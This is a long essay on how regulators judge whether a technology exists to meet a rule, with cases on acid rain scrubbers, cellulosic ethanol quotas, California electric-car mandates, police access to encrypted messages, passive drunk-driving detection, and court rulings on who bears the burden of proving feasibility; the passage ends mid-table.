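Regulators often overestimate the cost of their own rules, even though they have no obvious reason to exaggerate it. This suggests that many of the errors are honest, although some may start with industry. *Do Regulatory Agencies Overestimate the Compliance Costs of Their Regulations?*, a comment sent to the White House budget office, points out that agencies rely on firms' self-reported figures, which outsiders often cannot check because they are confidential.

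Experts also tend to look for solutions within their own field. OSHA's analysts knew ventilation well, so they expected foundries to ventilate and textile mills to put covers and filters on old machines. Instead, the foundries changed their resin, and many mills bought faster machines that happened to produce less dust. The analysts knew about these alternatives but based their estimates on the more familiar controls. If a ventilation engineer correctly says that fans alone can't meet a strict limit, others might conclude that the limit is infeasible.

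Specialists may also assess the general problem that interests their field when a rule requires solving only a much narrower one. For instance, recognising copies of known illegal images is less interesting as research than judging whether any given photograph is illegal, so a specialist in computer vision may not think to mention it.

Fear of blame makes experts more cautious still. If an engineer promises that a product will be ready and it fails, everyone knows whose promise it was. If the engineer says it cannot be done and another company does it five years later, few people remember. Suppose a failed promise would hurt the engineer's career ten times as much as excessive caution. It then makes sense to call a rule feasible only when the chance of success, p, satisfies

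p × 1 > (1 − p) × 10

which means that p must exceed 10/11, or about 91%. An engineer who thinks success is 80% likely will still say no. A regulator could learn more by asking for the probability and what it depends on.

Academic experts may need research grants, so they can benefit when a government decides that a problem needs more study. They may also sincerely believe that it does, because people usually research problems they think matter and are well placed to see what remains unknown. Their financial interest is a reason to get a second opinion, but it does not show that they are wrong.

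Finally, nobody can reliably predict inventions, so forecasts can be too optimistic as well as too pessimistic. OSHA was too optimistic when it counted on the new lead furnace.

### Acid rain

The American dispute over acid rain in the 1980s combined most of these motives. Coal contains sulphur, which becomes sulphur dioxide when it burns. In the air, the gas turns into sulphuric acid and falls with rain and snow. A scrubber removes it by spraying the smoke with a mixture of water and crushed limestone:

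CaCO₃ + SO₂ → CaSO₃ + CO₂

Battersea Power Station in London was already washing sulphur out of its smoke in the 1930s. By the end of the 1970s, power companies in the United States and Japan were buying commercial scrubbers, and in 1979 the EPA adopted a standard for new coal plants that in practice required them. The standard exempted older plants, which produced most of the pollution.

In 1980 Congress set up the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program, a ten-year research effort that cost more than $500 million. For most of the decade, the Reagan administration opposed new limits on the older plants, saying scientists needed to learn more first.

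The programme mainly studied how pollution travelled and what it did to lakes, forests, crops and buildings. These were real questions, and a scientist could support the research without wanting to protect power companies. Researchers confirmed that acid rain had damaged some lakes and streams, but found less evidence of widespread harm to forests than many people had feared. Many scientists also thought the government already knew enough to act, and a National Research Council committee had called for tighter controls in 1981. Scrubbers were available regardless of what the programme found about lakes.

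Power companies had a financial reason to prefer research to regulation, but their practical objections were real. Adding a scrubber to an old plant could cost more than $100 million. The scrubber took up space that some sites did not have, used part of the plant's electricity and produced large amounts of wet waste. These were arguments about economic feasibility and which plants to clean up first. The government helped pay for demonstrations of cheaper ways to burn coal cleanly. That research was worth doing, but companies could have fitted scrubbers to some of the worst plants while it went on.

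In November 1990, before the programme had published its final assessment, Congress required annual sulphur dioxide emissions to fall 10 million tons below 1980 levels. It let power companies trade permits, so plants that could cut emissions cheaply could sell permits to those that could not. Early industry estimates had put the cost as high as $1,500 a ton. According to Harrington and colleagues, permits were selling for about $150 a ton by the beginning of 1999.

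The tenfold difference exaggerates the industry's error, because a permit price reflects the cost of cutting one more ton at that moment, while forecasts often gave an average or a long-term cost. But the forecasts also missed several improvements. Analysts expected scrubbers to remove 80–85% of the sulphur dioxide, but the scrubbers typically removed about 95%. Analysts also thought older boilers could burn a mixture containing no more than 5% low-sulphur coal, but some plants found they could use 40% after minor changes.

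Competition between railways made low-sulphur coal from the western states much cheaper to deliver. Harrington and colleagues cite an estimate that railway deregulation and other changes unrelated to the law would have cut emissions by about two million tons anyway. Waiting probably made the clean-up cheaper for some plants, but much of that saving came from cheaper rail transport, not from the research the government had said it was waiting for.

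## When was the technology really missing?

In 2010 and 2011, American rules required fuel companies to buy millions of gallons of a fuel that nobody was producing. The companies objected, and a federal court largely agreed. Carmakers had a good case against California's first electric-car quotas. Security researchers have a strong case against laws that would open encrypted messages to the police. An American requirement for cars to detect drunk drivers is still in dispute.

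### Fuel from stalks and grass

Most American ethanol comes from maize kernels. Enzymes easily turn their starch into sugar, which yeast then ferments:

C₆H₁₂O₆ → 2C₂H₅OH + 2CO₂

Cellulosic ethanol comes from tougher plant material, such as stalks, grass and wood chips. Cellulose also consists of linked sugar molecules, but plants bind it tightly to other substances, including the lignin that makes wood stiff. A factory has to break up this structure with heat or acid, use more enzymes, and ferment some sugars that ordinary yeast cannot digest. Chemists knew how to do all of this, and the Canadian company Iogen had run a demonstration plant since 2004, but nobody was doing it on a commercial scale.

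In 2007 Congress nevertheless set yearly quotas for cellulosic fuel, rising to 16 billion gallons in 2022. In case production fell short, it told the EPA to forecast each year's output and lower the quota to match. The EPA had to base its forecast on one from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency. The figures for the first two years, and the quota and forecasts for 2012, come from *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

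| Millions of gallons | Original quota | EIA forecast | EPA forecast | Actual production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 2011 | 250 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 | 6.9 | 8.7 | about 0.02 |

Even the lowered quotas were impossible to meet with real fuel. In January 2012 the New York Times reported that fuel companies would pay about $6.8 million in penalties for the previous year.

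The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby group, sued the EPA over its 2012 forecast. One of its complaints was that the EPA had relied on the owners of planned cellulosic plants, who had predicted significant production for 2011 and made nothing. The judges accepted that the EPA had to ask the producers, as long as it treated their answers with caution. But the EPA had also written that it was weighing accuracy against "the objective of promoting growth in the industry". The court held that Congress had asked for a prediction of what would actually happen, and that the EPA had not taken "neutral aim at accuracy".

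The judges also said this was unlike ordinary technology forcing. Judge Stephen Williams summed up the policy as "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers." A carmaker facing an emission limit can hire engineers and build a cleaner car, but the EPA was putting pressure on refiners, who had no way to improve the fuel producers' factories.

The Institute lost its other argument, that the EPA should also lower the quota for "advanced biofuels", a broader category that includes cellulosic fuel. The court ruled that other advanced biofuels could make up for the shortfall in cellulosic fuel. The EIA expected 300 million gallons of imported sugarcane ethanol in 2012, and American factories could make 2.4 billion gallons of biodiesel a year. Production of these fuels was low mainly because demand was low, and a quota would help to raise it.

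Cellulosic ethanol never caught up with the original timetable. Several large plants failed or closed, including one DuPont had opened in Iowa. For 2022 the EPA required 630 million gallons of cellulosic fuel, about 4% of the 16 billion Congress had planned. Nearly all of the 2022 fuel was gas from landfills and similar sources, which the EPA began counting towards the quota in 2014.

### California's electric cars

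In 1990 California decided that 2% of the new cars large manufacturers delivered for sale in the state in 1998 must produce no emissions, rising to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In practice this meant battery cars. *Electric Vehicles*, a 1995 report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, recorded the carmakers' objection that without better batteries, electric cars would be expensive, limited in performance and hard to sell in such numbers.

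In the 1960s these companies had exaggerated how hard it was to clean up exhaust, so California had reason to check their claims. In 1995 it appointed four battery experts, who spent much of two months visiting battery and car manufacturers in the United States, Europe and Japan. One of them, Fritz Kalhammer, worked at the electric power industry's research institute, and power companies stood to gain from electric cars.

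The California Air Resources Board's *Resolution 96-12* (1996) lists the panel's main findings. Improved lead-acid and nickel-cadmium batteries would be ready for 1998. More advanced batteries were performing well in laboratories and test cars, but nobody was mass-producing them. Battery makers first had to run pilot production lines and test the batteries in fleets. Once a carmaker committed to buying batteries, building a factory and reaching volume production would take about two years, and bringing down costs and perfecting the process might take two more. If nothing went wrong, cars with these batteries could go on sale in 2000 or 2001. A committee of the National Academies, reviewing the carmakers' joint battery research programme, likewise thought 1998 was unrealistic.

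So existing technology could have met the rule on paper. The rule set no minimum range, so a carmaker could have delivered lead-acid cars in 1998. GM began leasing one, the EV1, in December 1996. But the board saw a substantial risk that too few people would want such cars, and that disappointed buyers would damage the market for better ones later.

In March 1996 the California Air Resources Board dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002 and kept the 10% requirement for 2003. In return, seven carmakers signed contracts to continue battery research and to sell cleaner petrol cars nationwide from 2001, three years before federal law could have required them. They also promised demonstration cars with advanced batteries. The board's announcement, *Consumer Driven Electric Vehicle Introduction Adopted by ARB*, put the number at up to 3,750, but a later account from the board gives a commitment of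 just over 1,800. In the announcement, the board also assured Californians that they would have more than 800,000 electric vehicles on the road by 2010.

The board acknowledged that the delay would make emissions higher in the first years than under the original rule, but it expected the cleaner petrol cars to make up the difference by 2010.

A second panel reported in 2000. Anderman, Kalhammer and MacArthur (2000), in *Advanced Batteries for Electric Vehicles*, found that lead-acid batteries for a range of 75 to 100 miles would make up at least half of the vehicle's weight. Nickel-metal hydride batteries were lighter and might last as long as the car, but they cost too much. At 10,000 packs a year, the panel estimated at least $350 per kilowatt-hour of storage, plus $1,200 per pack for other components. A 30-kilowatt-hour pack would therefore have cost

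30 × $350 + $1,200 = $11,700,

which is about $22,000 in 2025 money. Lithium-ion batteries were promising, but they typically lasted only two to four years and would have cost even more at that volume. The panel thought a breakthrough in cost was unlikely for six to eight years.

In 2001 California cut the share of 2003 sales that had to be battery cars from 4% to 2%, according to WardsAuto's *California eases electric vehicle mandate, but not enough for automakers* (2001). In 2003 it let carmakers comply with hybrids and a small number of fuel-cell cars instead.

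The panel's forecast held up well. Tesla delivered its first lithium-ion sports car in 2008, and Nissan introduced the cheaper Leaf at the end of 2010. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) gives an average price of $99 per kilowatt-hour for electric-car packs, so 30 kilowatt-hours would now cost about $3,000. California reached 800,000 sales, only if plug-in hybrids are included, around the end of 2020, ten years later than the board had promised.

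Fully electric cars made up 16.3% of California's new car sales in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6.4% nationally, according to the California Energy Commission's *California ZEV Sales Maintain Strong Performance in Q3 as 12,000 Drivers Benefit* (2026). Buyers still have reservations, and hybrids took a record 22.8% of the state's registrations in the first nine months of the year (Claims Journal, *California Hybrid Market Share Hits Record as EV Registrations Decline*, 2026).

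The carmakers were largely right about 1998, but that doesn't mean California should have waited to regulate. Every advanced-battery developer the first panel consulted said the rule had substantially accelerated investment and progress. Enforcing the original quotas might have attracted more money or left dealers with cars they couldn't sell.

### Police access to encrypted messages

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. If the police bring a warrant to the company that carried it, the company can hand over only scrambled data. Governments have therefore proposed "exceptional access", which would let investigators read encrypted messages when the law permits.

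Two phones can agree on a secret key even if somebody records everything they send each other. In a miniature version, both phones use the public numbers 5 and 23:

1. Alice's phone picks the secret number 6, divides 5⁶ by 23 and sends the remainder, 8.
2. Bob's phone picks the secret number 15, divides 5¹⁵ by 23 and sends the remainder, 19.
3. Alice's phone divides 19⁶ by 23, and Bob's divides 8¹⁵ by 23. Both get the remainder 2, which is their shared key.

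An eavesdropper sees 8 and 19 but not the secret numbers. Real systems use far larger numbers, so trying every possible secret would be hopeless. The phones can delete each key after use, a practice called forward secrecy, so a thief who steals today's key cannot read last month's messages.

#### Why access for one party weakens everyone's protection

In *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), fifteen computer scientists argued against exceptional access. One of them, Whitfield Diffie, had helped invent the Diffie-Hellman method of agreeing on encryption keys. The paper identifies three general problems with exceptional access.

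The first problem is that investigators can read old messages only if somebody keeps a way to unlock them, which defeats forward secrecy. The second is complexity. Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to add and test new features, and outsiders would find it harder to check these features for mistakes because the police would use them secretly. The third is that stored keys attract thieves. Security engineers normally protect valuable keys by keeping them offline or splitting them between several people, but the police want access too quickly for that.

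There is evidence that spies attack such systems. Abelson and colleagues cite a case in which Chinese agents got into Google's database of surveillance targets. In 2024, American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into telephone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps.

The risk also grows with the number of governments that have access. Suppose each agency has a 1% chance per year of losing its keys, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n agencies loses them within ten years is

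1 − 0.99¹⁰ⁿ

This is about 10% for one agency and over 99% for fifty. The 1% figure is invented, but a messaging company with customers worldwide would find it hard to give Britain access while refusing it to China.

Access is still possible, since a company can stop encrypting, but the researchers claim that nobody knows how to provide it without creating large-scale vulnerabilities. They asked governments to publish concrete technical requirements that outsiders could test. They also pointed out that the police had made poor forecasts of their own. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years agents would be able to understand no more than 40% of what they intercepted, but this did not happen.

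#### The case for access

Levy and Robinson (2018), who both worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, agreed in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* that the debate lacked details. They suggested that a company with legal authorisation could silently add an investigator to a suspect's group chat or call. The messages would stay encrypted, but the investigator could read them as an extra participant. Levy and Robinson compared this to an ordinary phone tap.

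Under what critics call the "ghost proposal", investigators would secretly join a conversation as an extra participant. This would not require a master key that could unlock everyone's messages, and it would not let investigators read messages sent before they joined. But the app would have to hide the extra participant, so every user would depend on software that could show a false list of who was in the conversation. A hacker or another government could try to exploit the same feature. Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp were among the 47 signatories of a 2019 letter opposing the idea.

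Another proposal is to check content on the phone before encrypting it, using techniques such as the hash matching that already works on unencrypted services. In August 2021, Apple announced a limited version for photographs that users were backing up to its servers. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Bugs in our Pockets* that Apple, despite using some of the best people in the field, had not achieved a secure, trustworthy and effective design. They found no way to give the police substantial benefits without unduly endangering law-abiding people. Phones have security flaws of their own, and scanning on them would not settle who controls the list of hashes.

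In 2022, Apple dropped its plan to scan photos on users' devices for child abuse material. That year, Levy and Robinson argued in *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* that companies could scan safely on users' devices in many situations, but that more work was needed.

Part of this disagreement is about values. Scholars Strategy Network's *How to Think about Access by Law Enforcement to Encrypted Electronic Data* reasonably argues that a security risk may be acceptable even if nobody can remove it. A legislature could decide that catching more criminals is worth some extra hacking, but it would have to admit that it was accepting that risk, and it could not honestly promise that only authorized people would have access.

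#### British and European law

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers order companies to remove encryption they have applied, but ministers must first consider whether this is technically feasible. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, order services to use approved technology to find child sexual abuse material, including in private messages. During the final debates on that law, a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom could do this only where it was "technically feasible" and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy.

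This condition settles less than it seems to. Scanning is feasible in the narrow sense that a phone can compare a photograph with a list, but the researchers object to such a system's effect on security, which a test of accuracy would not measure.

A company can comply with an order under the 2016 Act by weakening protection, as Apple did in February 2025. After newspapers reported a secret order for access to encrypted backups, Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users. In August the US director of national intelligence said Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but in October newspapers reported a new order limited to British users.

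As of late November 2026, European Union negotiators had provisionally left encrypted messages out of the permanent law on abuse images. The European Commission has separately planned a "technology roadmap" to look for ways to give the police lawful access to encrypted data without weakening cybersecurity. Doing that research before writing a mandate makes sense, because nobody has demonstrated a method that does both.

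### Detecting drunk drivers

In 2021 Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require new cars to have technology that stops or limits drunk driving. The system must work "passively", meaning the driver does nothing to operate it. It can measure alcohol, monitor how the person drives, or both. The rule was due in November 2024, with a possible extension of up to three years.

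NHTSA has not yet proposed a rule. It told Congress in its February 2026 report, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, that no car in production could passively measure whether a driver was over the legal limit. A research partnership with the car industry has worked on breath and touch sensors since 2008, but they are not ready for cars sold to the public. Driver-monitoring cameras are increasingly common, but most are designed to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness. NHTSA also needs an objective test that manufacturers can use to determine in advance whether a car will pass, and it is still developing devices that imitate a drunk person's breath.

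#### Why a small error rate matters

Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year. The report cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or about one trip in 1,800. Because sober trips are so much more common, even a small false positive rate affects many people. The share of stopped drivers who are sober is

f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + d × b]

where b is the share of trips with an impaired driver, f is the false positive rate and d is the share of impaired drivers the system catches. If d is 99.9%, the results are:

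| False positive rate | Sober trips stopped each year | Stopped drivers who are sober |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 billion | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 227 million | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23 million | 15% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.3 million | 2% |

NHTSA wrote that a system with 99.9% accuracy could cause "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year. If the system checked every trip and made an error on one sober trip in 1,000, the figure would be about 227 million. With about 235 million licensed drivers, that would stop the average driver about once a year, and some of those drivers would be on their way to a hospital. The agency knew of no technology that claimed to come close to 99.9% accuracy.

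The calculation may be too pessimistic for two reasons. First, the number of impaired trips comes from a survey taken during the pandemic, and people may not admit to driving drunk. If the true number were ten times higher, only 15% of the drivers stopped by a system with a 1-in-1,000 error rate would be sober. Second, a sensor that measures alcohol slightly wrongly will often misjudge somebody just under the limit, but it should rarely stop somebody who has drunk nothing. Regulators would need separate error rates for these groups.

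#### Breath testers that already work

Courts already order many convicted drunk drivers to install an ignition interlock, which prevents the car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. In *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026), the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving credits interlocks with stopping 5.7 million attempts to drive drunk. NHTSA also considers them effective for convicted drivers. They do not satisfy the 2021 law, which requires a passive system, because the driver has to blow into a tube.

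Congress could drop that word and require interlocks in every new car using existing technology. If every car had an interlock and each test took ten seconds, Americans would spend about 630 million hours a year on the tests, or nearly three hours per driver. Many sober people would resent this, and the devices would need regular calibration.

A cheaper alternative is to make sure every convicted drunk driver gets an interlock. MADD gives half the states failing grades on their interlock laws. But interlocks for convicted drivers would leave most of the problem unsolved, because fewer than one in ten drunk drivers in fatal crashes has a recent drunk-driving conviction.

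A car could also use an imperfect passive sensor to decide when to ask for a breath test. Suppose both tests wrongly flag one sober driver in 1,000 and their errors are independent. The first would flag 227 million sober trips, but the second would clear all except 227,000. In practice the errors would overlap, since mouthwash could trigger both sensors. A system that sometimes requires a breath test also might not count as passive.

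The dispute is also political. Reason Foundation's *Examining ignition kill switch mandates for technology that isn't ready* argues that Congress has mandated something that doesn't exist and that simpler measures would be more cost-effective. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against defunding the rule (Hoodline, 2026). The evidence in NHTSA's report supports the objection that no fully passive and accurate system exists in 2026. But drunk driving killed 12,429 people in 2023, which is a strong reason to use the available devices more widely in the meantime.

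### Signs of a real gap

The easiest sign to check is the absence of a working example anywhere. The search has to include other countries, other industries and small suppliers, because the regulated firms may have no reason to mention a rival's product. The example also has to work under the conditions in the rule. A demonstration plant shows that chemists can make ethanol from straw, but not that anyone can sell 500 million gallons of it. When the EPA first postponed the 1976 nitrogen oxide limit in 1973, there was no such example, but by 1976 some Volvos met the limit.

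A conflict in principle between two requirements is stronger evidence that a technology is missing than a lack of success so far. More money and time improved batteries and may improve alcohol sensors, but they cannot produce a decryption key that works only for honest people, because a key works for anyone who has it. An objector who claims this kind of conflict should be able to name the two requirements. If the obstacle is only that nobody has succeeded yet, how hard people have tried matters. Battery developers spent more than $500 million in the five years before the 2000 report, which makes their remaining difficulties more believable than those of a company that has hardly tried.

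Expert agreement is most persuasive when the experts have nothing to gain from their answer, or would gain from the opposite one. Kalhammer's employer would have benefited if batteries had been ready, yet he and his colleagues reported that the best ones were not. NHTSA's report is weaker on this point because its statement that no technology is reliable enough to support a requirement relies partly on industry experts. Neutral experts also depend on companies for information. Nearly all the organisations that informed California's second panel gave it confidential data that outsiders could not check.

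The last sign is that no simpler reading of the rule would serve its purpose. Sugarcane ethanol could help meet the broader quota for advanced biofuels, though not the cellulosic quota. Police who cannot read messages in transit can still get a warrant to search a suspect's phone or, in some countries, to hack it. This is slower and doesn't always work, but it serves part of the purpose without weakening everyone else's encryption. Where a simpler measure achieves only part of what legislators want, they can adopt it immediately and leave the rest until somebody has a method that works.

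## Who has to prove that a rule can or cannot be met?

A regulator may have to decide before anyone knows for certain whether companies can meet a rule, so the law has to settle who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The same inconclusive test results lead to enforcement if companies must prove that no method exists, but to delay if the regulator must prove that one does.

### The carmakers' request for another year

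The Clean Air Act set four conditions for suspending the 1975 exhaust limits. The delay had to be essential to the public interest, and the companies had to have tried in good faith to meet the limits. The companies also had to establish that effective technology was not available in time, and there had to be no sign in the National Academy of Sciences' study or other information that it was. William Ruckelshaus refused a suspension in May 1972, mainly because the companies had not proved the technology was unavailable.

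They had plenty of evidence. Carmakers and their suppliers had supplied data on 500 test vehicles, only one of which had met both limits, and none had covered the required 50,000 miles. EPA staff answered with a prediction:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

A factor above 1 means that a car gets dirtier with age. The Academy used 2.5. For Ford's cars, the EPA calculated an average of 0.80 for hydrocarbons, which implied that the cars would get cleaner. A car that emits 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.75 grams at 50,000 miles by the Academy's factor, well over the limit of 0.41, but only 0.24 grams by the EPA's. GM had tested few cars with the best type of catalyst, so the EPA took GM cars with no converter and assumed that Engelhard's converter would work as well on them as on Fords.

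GM argued that only technology already in existence counted as available. Judge Harold Leventhal rejected this argument in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) because engineers could keep improving a system during the roughly two years it took to prepare a factory. But he held that the companies only had to show that the technology was more likely than not to be unavailable. Once their road tests had done so, the EPA had to show that its contrary prediction was reliable. The agency had relied on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical GM car, had not estimated its margin of error, and had never explained why Ford's cars would get cleaner. The court sent the decision back to Ruckelshaus, who later granted the companies the extra year.

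The judges put this burden on the EPA partly because they thought a wrongful refusal would do more harm than a wrongful delay. George Allen, an EPA official, had argued that a wrongful delay was worse, because the agency could relax a limit that turned out to be impossible but probably couldn't withdraw a delay that companies had relied on. Judge Leventhal replied that relaxing the limit late would punish the company that had done best. Ford seemed to be ahead of GM. If GM failed in 1974, the government would probably loosen the limit to suit GM, and Ford would be left selling cars that drove worse because of their better controls.

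A year's delay seemed relatively harmless. The Academy thought it would have little effect on total pollution, since 1974 models already had to emit 80% less hydrocarbons and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. People might also keep older, dirtier cars for longer if the 1975 models were expensive and unpleasant to drive.

This reasoning depends on the assumption that the delay would last one year. The judges called the 1976 deadline absolute, but Congress later put off the original hydrocarbon limit until 1980. The judges might have decided differently if they had weighed five years of extra pollution.

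Judge David Bazelon agreed that the EPA should reconsider, but wrote that he did not know enough about the test data to say whether the methods were valid. He would have let the companies question the agency about its assumptions before it decided, even if this took another 30 days.

### The dust from a cement kiln

The Clean Air Act requires that limits for new factories be based on the best system of emission reduction that the EPA "determines has been adequately demonstrated", taking cost into account. In 1971 the agency limited the dust from new cement kilns to 0.30 pounds per ton of raw material. Manufacturers objected that a limit was not adequately demonstrated unless existing plants could meet it.

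Leventhal's opinion in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) rejected this because the law was about what new plants could achieve. The EPA could make a reasonable projection from existing technology, but it had less freedom to predict than in the car case because the limit applied to new plants immediately. Later that year, the D.C. Circuit stated the distinction more clearly in *Essex Chem. Corp. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), saying that the equipment has to be demonstrated and the limit achievable.

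The EPA still lost the first round because of how it had handled its evidence. Its main support was a test at the Dragon Cement plant in Pennsylvania, where a kiln with a fabric filter emitted 0.20 pounds per ton. The agency did not release the details until four months after it adopted the rule. Ralph Striker, an engineer who analysed them for one of the manufacturers, then found that the reported gas flow was too low for the reported amount of raw material. Heating limestone gives off a predictable amount of carbon dioxide, and the gas flow implied that the kiln was processing about 22 tons of raw material an hour, but the report gave 44. Striker concluded that the true gas flow, and the dust it carried, was about twice as high as reported. That would put emissions at 0.40 pounds per ton, well over the limit.

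The EPA did not answer Striker, and its lawyers told the court that the tests had not been the primary basis for the rule. The judges did not decide whether he was right, but ordered the agency to respond. They also doubted a separate limit on how much the dust could obscure the view behind it, which inspectors judged by eye. In an earlier government test, six trained inspectors had rated a plume known to have 0% opacity. All six rated it above zero, and three rated it above 20%. The cement limit was 10%, so a plant that met it might still fail the inspection.

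According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Train* (1975), the court upheld the standards after the EPA had dealt with the court's questions. Judge Leventhal had noted in 1973 that an agency's failure to disclose its data promptly did not automatically suspend a rule, so a dispute over evidence need not delay compliance.

### Lead and cotton dust

OSHA proposed in 1975 to cut the limit on lead in workplace air to 100 micrograms per cubic metre, and in 1978 it adopted a limit of 50. Earlier rules had required employers to use ventilation and similar controls as far as "feasible", and respirators for the rest. OSHA left that word out of the lead rule and required employers to meet the limit without relying on respirators. The lead industry argued that the agency therefore had to prove that every workplace could comply.

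In *United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980), the D.C. Circuit required much less. OSHA had to show only a reasonable possibility that a typical firm could meet the limit in most of its operations. Chief Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that OSHA could not make workers wait for "the Godot of scientific certainty". Once OSHA had made its showing, the industry was presumed able to comply, and the burden of proof passed to employers. A company could ask for a temporary variance, or defend itself against a citation by proving that the limit was impossible for a particular job or even for the whole industry.

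The court upheld most of the rule but told OSHA to reconsider whether it was feasible for 38 industries, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC v. Marshall* (1980). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Lead* (1981) reworded the disputed clause to match the ruling.

The presumption that the rule could be met turned out to be wrong for lead recyclers, but they could use respirators instead. OSHA's mistake would have done more damage if they had been forced to either comply fully or close.

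In *American Textile Manufacturers v. Donovan* (1981), cotton manufacturers argued that OSHA must also show that a rule's benefits justified its costs. The Reagan administration had recently proposed this approach for agencies such as OSHA (Environmental Law Reporter, 1981). The U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress had already settled the question by requiring protection "to the extent feasible", which meant as far as the industry was capable of providing it. If a comparison of costs and benefits favoured a dust limit of 1,000 micrograms but the industry could achieve 500, OSHA could not settle for 1,000. OSHA did first have to show a significant risk to health, as the Court had ruled a year earlier in a case about benzene.

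The justices judged feasibility for the industry as a whole. OSHA accepted that some marginal employers might close, but its consultants had found that the industry would survive a stricter rule costing $2.7 billion. OSHA estimated that its own rule would cost $656.5 million.

The manufacturers complained that OSHA had based this figure on an industry estimate for somewhat looser limits. The Court agreed that an estimate for the actual rule would have been better, but it accepted the figure as reasonable because the industry had refused to share survey data that OSHA needed to make such an estimate. Otherwise, a company could win its case by withholding the evidence against it.

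### Airbags

*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) was about a federal agency's decision to cancel a car safety rule. In 1977 the US government had required new cars to protect people in a crash without any action on their part, which carmakers could do with either airbags or seat belts that closed automatically. Officials expected the rule to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. By 1981 carmakers planned to use automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and most of these belts would be easy to detach. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration cancelled the rule, saying it could no longer predict that many more people would wear belts. Insurance companies sued.

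The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that NHTSA should have considered requiring airbags. The agency's objection applied to detachable belts, and the agency had found airbags effective. Justice Byron White wrote that the car industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag" and lost.

Courts would review the cancellation of a rule by the same standard as its adoption, so NHTSA could not just cite "substantial uncertainty". It could drop a rule because of serious doubts, but it had to explain from the evidence why they justified doing so. The Court left NHTSA free to reject airbags for good reasons, but Congress later required them, starting with 1998 cars.

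### Lead pigments in Europe

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, puts more of the burden on companies. A company needs permission to use certain especially dangerous substances. If it cannot show that it adequately controls the risk, it must show that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists.

In 2016 the European Commission allowed a Dutch company, DCC Maastricht, to keep selling two lead chromate pigments for industrial paints and plastics, including paint for road markings. The pigments can cause cancer and harm unborn children. Sweden objected that lead-free substitutes were already available, and challenged the decision in court. DCC said the substitutes did not match the brightness and durability of its pigments in every use.

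As a compromise, the Commission had limited the permission to cases where substitutes did not perform well enough, and told users of the pigments to report later on what alternatives they had. In *Sweden v Commission* (2019), the EU's General Court treated these conditions as evidence that the Commission had not finished checking for alternatives. The applicant, DCC, had to prove that there was no suitable alternative, and if real doubt remained after a proper investigation, the Commission had to refuse. The court annulled the permission, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2021. Neither court found that substitutes would work for every use, so the Commission could still approve particular uses if DCC proved that they had no suitable alternative.

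A strict burden of proof can suddenly shut down a useful product. In 2023, the Court of Justice annulled part of a permission for chromium trioxide, which manufacturers use in metal plating. To avoid a sudden halt, it left the permission in force for up to a year while the Commission decided again.

### Deference to American agencies since 2024

Under a 1984 ruling known as *Chevron*, American judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law until the Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what words such as "available" and "feasible" mean. The D.C. Circuit also interpreted the law for itself in 1973, when it overruled the EPA and held that the 1975 car limits did not cover light trucks.

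*Loper Bright* left in place judges' deference to agencies on facts, such as how long a catalyst lasts. In 2025 the Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies' factual judgements in environmental impact studies. But agencies must still explain their decisions. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), five justices blocked an air pollution rule because the EPA had probably failed to answer an objection about what would happen if some states dropped out.

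Carbon capture is one case where these principles might apply. In 2024 the EPA decided that capturing 90% of a power plant's carbon dioxide was "adequately demonstrated" and based limits for some coal and gas plants on it. In June 2025, under a new president, it proposed repealing the limits, arguing that this level of capture had not been adequately demonstrated. A court would now interpret the phrase for itself but would still defer to the agency on how well the equipment had worked. Agencies get that deference whether they find that a technology exists or that it doesn't. A new government can therefore reverse the finding even if the technology has barely changed, as long as its officials give the kind of explanation that *State Farm* requires.

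### Which mistake does less harm?

A regulator can require the impossible or excuse the possible. Let p be the chance that companies can meet the rule, I the loss if the regulator enforces an impossible rule, and D the loss if it delays a possible one. Enforcing the rule does less expected harm when

p × D > (1 − p) × I, or p > I / (I + D)

The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Loss from enforcing an impossible rule | Loss from a needless delay | Confidence needed to enforce |
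|---|---|---|---|
| Short delay, no exemptions | $3 billion | $0.5 billion | 86% |
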